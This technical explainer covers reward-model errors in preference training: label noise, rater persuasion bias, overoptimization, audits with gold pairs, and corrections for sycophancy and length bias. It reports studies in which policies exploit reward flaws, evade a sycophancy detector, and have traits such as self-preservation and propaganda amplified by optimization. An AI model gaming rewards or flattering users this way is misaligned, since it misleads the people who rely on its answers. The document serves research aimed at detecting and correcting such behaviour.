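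Recent work makes the role of the number of labels more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing more to extract from the labels and may do harm. Doubling the useful amount of divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. For best-of-N selection, K is roughly log N − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows about in proportion to the number of labels.

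Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The predicted dependence on M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in peak gains with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% when random choices changed 33.6% of the labels. They suggest that the pattern takes more data to become as clear when labels are noisy. Noise thus makes a given amount of optimization riskier without changing how the safe amount grows with the data. The gold model also defined what counted as good, so the tests would have counted any persuasion bias in it as quality.

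### Rare errors that are very large

A few large random errors can determine which answer is selected, even when they are unrelated to quality. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gains 100 points. With 16 candidates, such an answer appears in only 1.6% of batches, and the winner's quality averages 1.74. With 1,000 candidates, such an answer appears in 63% of batches and wins each of them. The winner's average quality falls to 1.37, compared with 3.24 without the flaw.

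Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the extreme version of this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error in the reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting policy, even if its answers are no better than before. The policy only has to produce answers whose rewards are far too high slightly more often, which adds very little KL divergence. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

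The error's independence from quality matters as much as its tails. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of quality, so the score is unbiased. But only middling answers, those within one standard deviation of average quality, have any error, and that error has a standard deviation of 2. More than 99% of the answers that score above 4 are middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. The limit works out closer to 1, the top of the middling range, but their point still holds because stricter selection cannot push average quality past that level.

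The same thing could happen with raters if some kinds of answers are much harder to judge than others, even if no rater favors those answers on average. With few labels, the reward model would make larger errors on them in both directions, and selection would pick the ones it overrated.

There is little evidence of the catastrophic version in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings of text. If a policy produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, it would gain only 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35, more than twice that of choosing the best of 1,000 answers. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they think errors in real reward models probably do depend on quality.

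Optimization can therefore amplify random error as well as systematic error, because an optimizer exploits any error that remains in the score. But random noise doesn't push the policy toward any particular kind of answer if random flips are equally likely whichever answer is better and affect fewer than half the labels, the reward model has enough labels and capacity to average them out, and no rare answers get greatly inflated scores. Under the same conditions, persuasion bias still makes the policy's answers more convincing than an unbiased reward would, and the developer can't remove this effect by buying more labels from the same raters.

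### Labeling the policy's own answers again

Developers often repeat the process by asking raters to compare the trained policy's new answers and then training a new reward model. Suppose each round in the best-of-16 example shifts the policy's average to that of the winning answers and leaves the spread unchanged. If the raters' bias stays the same, convincingness rises by 0.79 each round, or 12.6 over 16 rounds. If each round uses only fresh labels, the random drift in any other feature changes direction from round to round, so it typically grows from 0.08 after one round to only 0.32 after 16. No real policy could keep gaining 0.79 in convincingness every round, but shared errors add up across rounds as they do across a batch.

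New labels help with some errors. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. The gain comes from correcting the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, which raters can now see and reject, and not from removing ordinary noise in the scores. The calculation also assumes the labels are right.

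Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, examine a different problem with repeated labeling, in which an unwanted trait is correlated with quality in the policy's own answers. They trained a policy to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

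In 41.2% of the pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures of 36.1% and 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

On a general set of prompts, optimization then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 20% to 60% with best-of-16 selection, and to nearly 100% with PPO or DPO training. Similar experiments with brand promotion, political propaganda and self-preservation also amplified the unwanted trait. When the researchers made the two kinds of answers equally good, best-of-N selection no longer increased mentions of AI.

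Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models trained by other developers. All four scored the version without the keyword higher when the content was similar, but best-of-N selection with these models still made the keyword more common, because the answers that contained it were better. This is an example of the positive correlation between quality and style described above. If a policy's best answers are also its most confident ones, confidence will increase even without persuasion bias, so a rise in confidence after training does not prove that the raters were biased.

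To see whether more labeling would help, the researchers took the best policy from each round, collected rankings of its answers to 2,560 new prompts and added them to the earlier data. They then trained a new reward model and restarted from the original policy. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth. By then, most of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so choosing between them no longer rewarded it. But the policy's quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

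Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the keyword into their starting policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. Their raters also had no preference for the keyword, so the new labels could dilute a pattern that existed only in the policy's answers. Raters with a persuasion bias would add to the pattern whenever one answer sounded more convincing than the other. Labels on equally convincing pairs would no longer reward style, but they wouldn't train the reward model to discount it. Later labels could also become less accurate if training makes wrong answers harder to spot, as Wen and colleagues found in their study of human approval.

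## Combining the tests and choosing a correction

No single test described so far can separate noise, persuasion bias and legitimate disagreement, but combining them can. The results also help a developer choose a correction, because most corrections address only one kind of error.

### One audit in five steps

1. Draw a random sample of pairs from the dataset and have five raters label each one, with the original instructions and time limits.
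2. A few days later, show each rater some of the same pairs again without their earlier choices.
3. Mix in gold pairs. The wrong answer should be the more convincing one in half of them, and the right answer in the other half.
4. Show raters a plain and a convincing version of the same answer, both produced by the double rewrite.
5. Train a reward model on the dataset. Have a policy draft 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers to questions with known answers, and ask a separate group how convincing the top-scoring answers are.

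The rewrites come after the gold pairs because seeing two versions of one answer side by side reveals to labelers what is being tested. The fifth step needs a baseline because a policy's correct answers may also be its most convincing. A fair baseline is the average convincingness of the correct answers in each batch.

| Test | Random noise | Persuasion bias | Legitimate disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
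| Several raters | Low agreement | Often high agreement, even on wrong answers | Low agreement |
| Same rater again | Raters agree with themselves no more than with others | Little or no gap between the two rates | Raters agree with themselves much more than with others |
| Gold pairs | Equal error rates on both kinds | More errors where the wrong answer is convincing | Few errors on either kind |
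| Style rewrites | Choices split evenly and change on repetition | Most raters choose the convincing version | Raters split into stable camps |
| More candidates | No steady drift in convincingness beyond the baseline | Convincingness rises beyond the baseline | Drift only toward a taste that most raters share |

Real datasets contain all three. Suppose raters agree with themselves on 75% of pairs and with each other on 65%, and their error rates on the two kinds of gold pairs are 30% and 20%. Raters change 25% of their choices on repetition, which is evidence of instability. The 10-point gap between the agreement rates implies that raters also differ in stable ways, with a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 22 points, in their chances of choosing a given answer. The gold pairs give a = 1.12 and b = 0.27, so the persuasion bias is about a quarter as strong as the effect of correctness.

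If the developer's instructions allow raters to reward clear prose, as most do, the rewrite test will give the same result as it would under persuasion bias. The developer can then use the gold pairs to check whether this preference leads raters to choose incorrect answers. To estimate roughly how much of any rise in the fifth step comes from the raters, the developer can compare it with the rise from a second reward model trained on randomly shuffled labels.

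### How many gold pairs the audit needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs

pairs of each kind = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With error rates of 30% and 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01 = 290 pairs of each kind, or 580 in total, with one label per pair. The same 10-point difference requires about 390 pairs of each kind if the rates are 55% and 45%, and about 140 if they are 15% and 5%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

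Good gold pairs often cost more than labels, so the developer may want to collect several labels on each pair. If five raters label every pair and their errors on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many labels. For each kind of pair, that means about 640 labels on 128 pairs, instead of 290 labels on 290 pairs. Every rater should see both kinds equally often, so that one careless rater raises both error rates.

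### More raters, more time and better tools

If the audit finds mostly noise, the developer can add raters and take majority votes, or use a noise-corrected loss. If it finds legitimate disagreement, the remedy is to clarify the instructions or ask about each standard separately, since a preference isn't wrong just because most raters don't share it.

Voting helps less when raters get the same items wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the most common of about five ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters had been equally accurate and their errors independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. So raters tended to fail on the same sentences, because those sentences were either hard to check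 or misleading.

The same study tested whether an AI fact-checker helps raters. The fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, and the researchers showed different raters different parts of its output. They focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, on which its accuracy was about 60%. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. This material helped when the fact-checker's verdict, which these raters didn't see, was right (79.3% with it, 71.3% without) and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong (64.0% with it, 61.5% without).

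Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% on sentences where the verdict was correct, but where it was wrong, they did worse than they would have without help. A tool that presents arguments for a conclusion can therefore add its own persuasion bias.

Practice may help raters more than either kind of tool. In a later round, raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without help, up from 75.1%, although some of that gain may reflect who chose to return. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced it.

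More time also helped participants judge the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026). But among participants with enough time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without access. The researchers call the differences modest and suggest that constant access may have reduced attention to whether sources were credible.

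Another approach changes how raters see the answers. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that breaks both answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links those on the same topic. The interface raised the accuracy of 160 crowd raters from 61.6% to 66.3% but added 18 seconds per comparison. It might also reduce persuasion bias, because a list of claims removes much of an answer's tone, but the experiment didn't measure that. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the original HH-RLHF label, which may itself be biased, and they had excluded pairs with large differences in length. Gold pairs with convincing wrong answers would be a better test.

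Using experts is an obvious remedy, but the developer has to verify their expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, other crowdworkers 69.0%, and local students with a background in the subject 80.8%. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a clearer difference between experts and crowdworkers. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way, though the 48% depends partly on how many crowdworkers judged each reply.

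None of these experiments measured b before and after the change. Better raters can help even if b stays the same, as in Wu and Aji's experiment, where experts liked length about as much as the crowd did but cared far more about correctness. In the worked example of the gold-label test, a was 1.18 and b was 0.56. Raising a to 2 while b stayed at 0.56 would cut the error rates from 35% to 19% and from 15% to 7%, and the ratio b/a from 0.47 to 0.28. A reward model trained on the new labels would reward style less relative to correctness.

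### Correcting many labels with a few gold ones

When better raters are too expensive for the whole dataset, a developer can have them label a small random sample, or check that sample with a test or answer key, and use the results to correct the remaining labels statistically.

Suppose 10,000 pairs each contain one confident and one hedged answer, exactly one of which is right. Ordinary raters prefer the confident answer in 60% of the pairs. The developer gets gold labels for 100 pairs chosen at random. On those 100, the raters preferred the confident answer 62 times, but it was right only 51 times. The raters therefore overrate confidence by about 11 points, and the corrected estimate is that the confident answer is right in 60 − 11 = 49% of the full dataset.

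*ABC-Align* applies this kind of correction to each training update instead of to an average. Earlier methods remove all of the estimated bias, which makes the result depend heavily on a few gold labels. *ABC-Align* removes only a fraction of it. With plenty of cheap labels, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the bias of the cheap labels, n is the number of gold labels and S is the part of the gold labels' variance that the cheap labels can't predict. (This a is not the coefficient on quality.) If the bias is large or gold labels are plentiful, a approaches 1 and the correction removes nearly all of the bias.

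The table continues the example, with the confident answer right in half of all pairs and the raters wrong on 20% of pairs. It shows the typical error (root mean square) of each estimate in percentage points.

| Estimate | Raters overrate confidence by 10 points | By 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary labels only | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 gold labels only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Full correction | 4.4 | 4.5 |
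| Best partial correction | 3.7 | 1.8 |

With a 2-point bias, the full correction adds more error than it removes, because the error from having only 100 gold labels is larger than the bias. The best partial correction uses a = 0.20 and leaves 1.6 points of bias. With a 10-point bias, the best a is 0.86 and about 1.4 points remain. The table assumes the developer knows the size of the bias, while *ABC-Align* has to estimate the balance during training.

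Leaving some bias in place makes sense if all errors are equally harmful, but the remaining bias still favors confident answers, and its effects can add up over repeated rounds of training. The paper also describes a variant that gradually eliminates the remaining bias. A developer worried about persuasion would probably prefer that variant, or choose a value of a larger than the formula gives.

In the paper's hardest test with real prompts, 1% of the training pairs kept their human labels and a simulated teacher labeled the rest, with 20% of its labels flipped at random. The resulting reward model ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the human labels alone. Those flips were random noise, so a second experiment is more relevant here. Its teachers were small reward models whose disagreements with people were concentrated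 on verbosity and formatting, and 5% of the human labels were kept. With the best teacher, which agreed with people on 82% of pairs, accuracy was 76%, compared with 72% for the unbiased correction and 66% for human labels alone.

A teacher with random weights, which agreed with people half the time, still raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. That teacher had no information about preferences, so part of the method's advantage must come from something other than the teacher's judgments, perhaps steadier training.

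The paper treats human labels as the truth. To correct persuasion bias, the developer has to put the ordinary human labels in the teacher's role and get gold labels from a source that convincing answers don't mislead. The gold labels must also cover a random sample of the dataset. The gold pairs from the audit don't meet this last requirement without reweighting, because the developer chose them to contain equal numbers of convincing right and wrong answers.

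### A penalty on agreement with false beliefs

Other corrections change the reward and leave the labels alone. Counterfactual training examples and Bias-Adjusted DPO both aim at a named feature. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ and m₀ are the previous section's averages of e^(βr) over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. The paper proves that this penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy among all those that agree with the mistake no more often than the starting policy does.

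Suppose β is 1, correcting answers always score 1, and agreeing answers score 0 or 2 equally often. The average scores are equal, but m₁ is 4.19 and m₀ is 2.72, so training would raise agreement from 50% to 61%. A penalty of 0.43 on agreeing answers would keep agreement at 50% but wouldn't lower it, so the policy would still endorse half of users' mistakes after training.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which limits agreement only on average. Both versions need a way to detect answers that endorse the belief. Selective framing and mild endorsement are easy to miss, and the policy can learn to exploit whatever the detector misses.

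For example, suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the mistake and score one point more than the rest. The detector catches four fifths of the agreeing answers, and a penalty removes the extra point from each. With β = 1, undetected agreement grows from 10% of all answers to 23%. With β = 3, it grows to 69%, and total agreement reaches 83%, compared with 95% without the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. The penalty would be harder to apply to persuasion, because a confident tone is a fault only when the answer doesn't justify it. Detecting that fault would require identifying which answers are wrong, and a developer who could do that could reward correctness directly.

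### Biases that move when corrected

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

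The length penalty made answers shorter, but also more confident and more often wrong, which makes it a poor choice for a developer trying to reduce persuasion bias. Confidence and accuracy didn't change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. A model trained to be brief may drop hedges first because they add length.

Sycophancy could increase in a similar way. Among 14,375 responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore favor siding with the poster, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

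A fixed test set can't rule out such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies for which all scores on the test set are identical, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer. After optimization, the same correction succeeds fully with the first policy, succeeds but causes side effects with the second, shifts the bias to another feature with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth. They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two unrelated starting policies, with best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. The developer should therefore repeat the fifth step of the audit after every correction.

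*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces several biases together by editing only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. For each feature on a list that includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, the method learns which direction in that representation goes with the feature and how far to reduce the score's dependence on it. For a new dataset, it picks the features that influence the scores most, without using preference labels.

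Editing five reward models raised their accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The 18-point gain was on pairs where style conflicts with the human preference, and it raised accuracy only from 33% to 51%, which is about as good as guessing. In policy training, one original reward model lengthened a Qwen policy's answers from 274 to 331 words, while the edited version lengthened them only to 285. The edited model also led to lower sycophancy ratings and slightly higher quality ratings. With a Llama policy, quality was about the same.

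The method can correct only the features on its list. It also limits how much each edit can reduce accuracy on existing preference labels. If those labels favor unjustified confidence, the limit preserves some of the bias that the edit is supposed to remove. The main training results cover verbosity, sycophancy and overall quality but not confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.

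### Errors that every judge shares

Some developers average several reward models or language-model judges and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this misses. Disagreement measures only the part of the judges' errors that averaging removes. If J judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and none is more generous overall than the others, then

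expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Each judge's error variance, σ², is the sum of the panel's disagreement and the variance of its average error. With five judges, σ² = 1 and independent errors, the average error has a variance of 0.20 and disagreement is 0.80. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average error rises to 0.84 and disagreement falls to 0.16. The panel with correlated errors therefore looks more reliable because its judges agree more, even though its average is less accurate.

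Analyzing the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, and the same limit applies to votes when all raters share a bias.

Averaging judges' scores still removes errors specific to one judge. In a test on grade-school math problems with up to 32 candidate answers, the average of five judges' scores picked out a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did. More complex ways of combining the scores did not reliably beat the plain average. In another test, four judges provided only about as much information as 1.5 independent judges would.

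The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. Sending low-confidence sentences to human raters improved overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters saw the evidence. But if the fact-checker makes the same mistake all 50 times, its confidence is 100% and no human rater sees the sentence.

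Gold labels can mislead such an audit too. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in a single source of gold scores look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Using two sources whose errors are unrelated, such as an automatic checker and an independent expert, avoids this problem. Worst-case guarantees still require a lot of data. The bound they calculated with 80 certification prompts was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.
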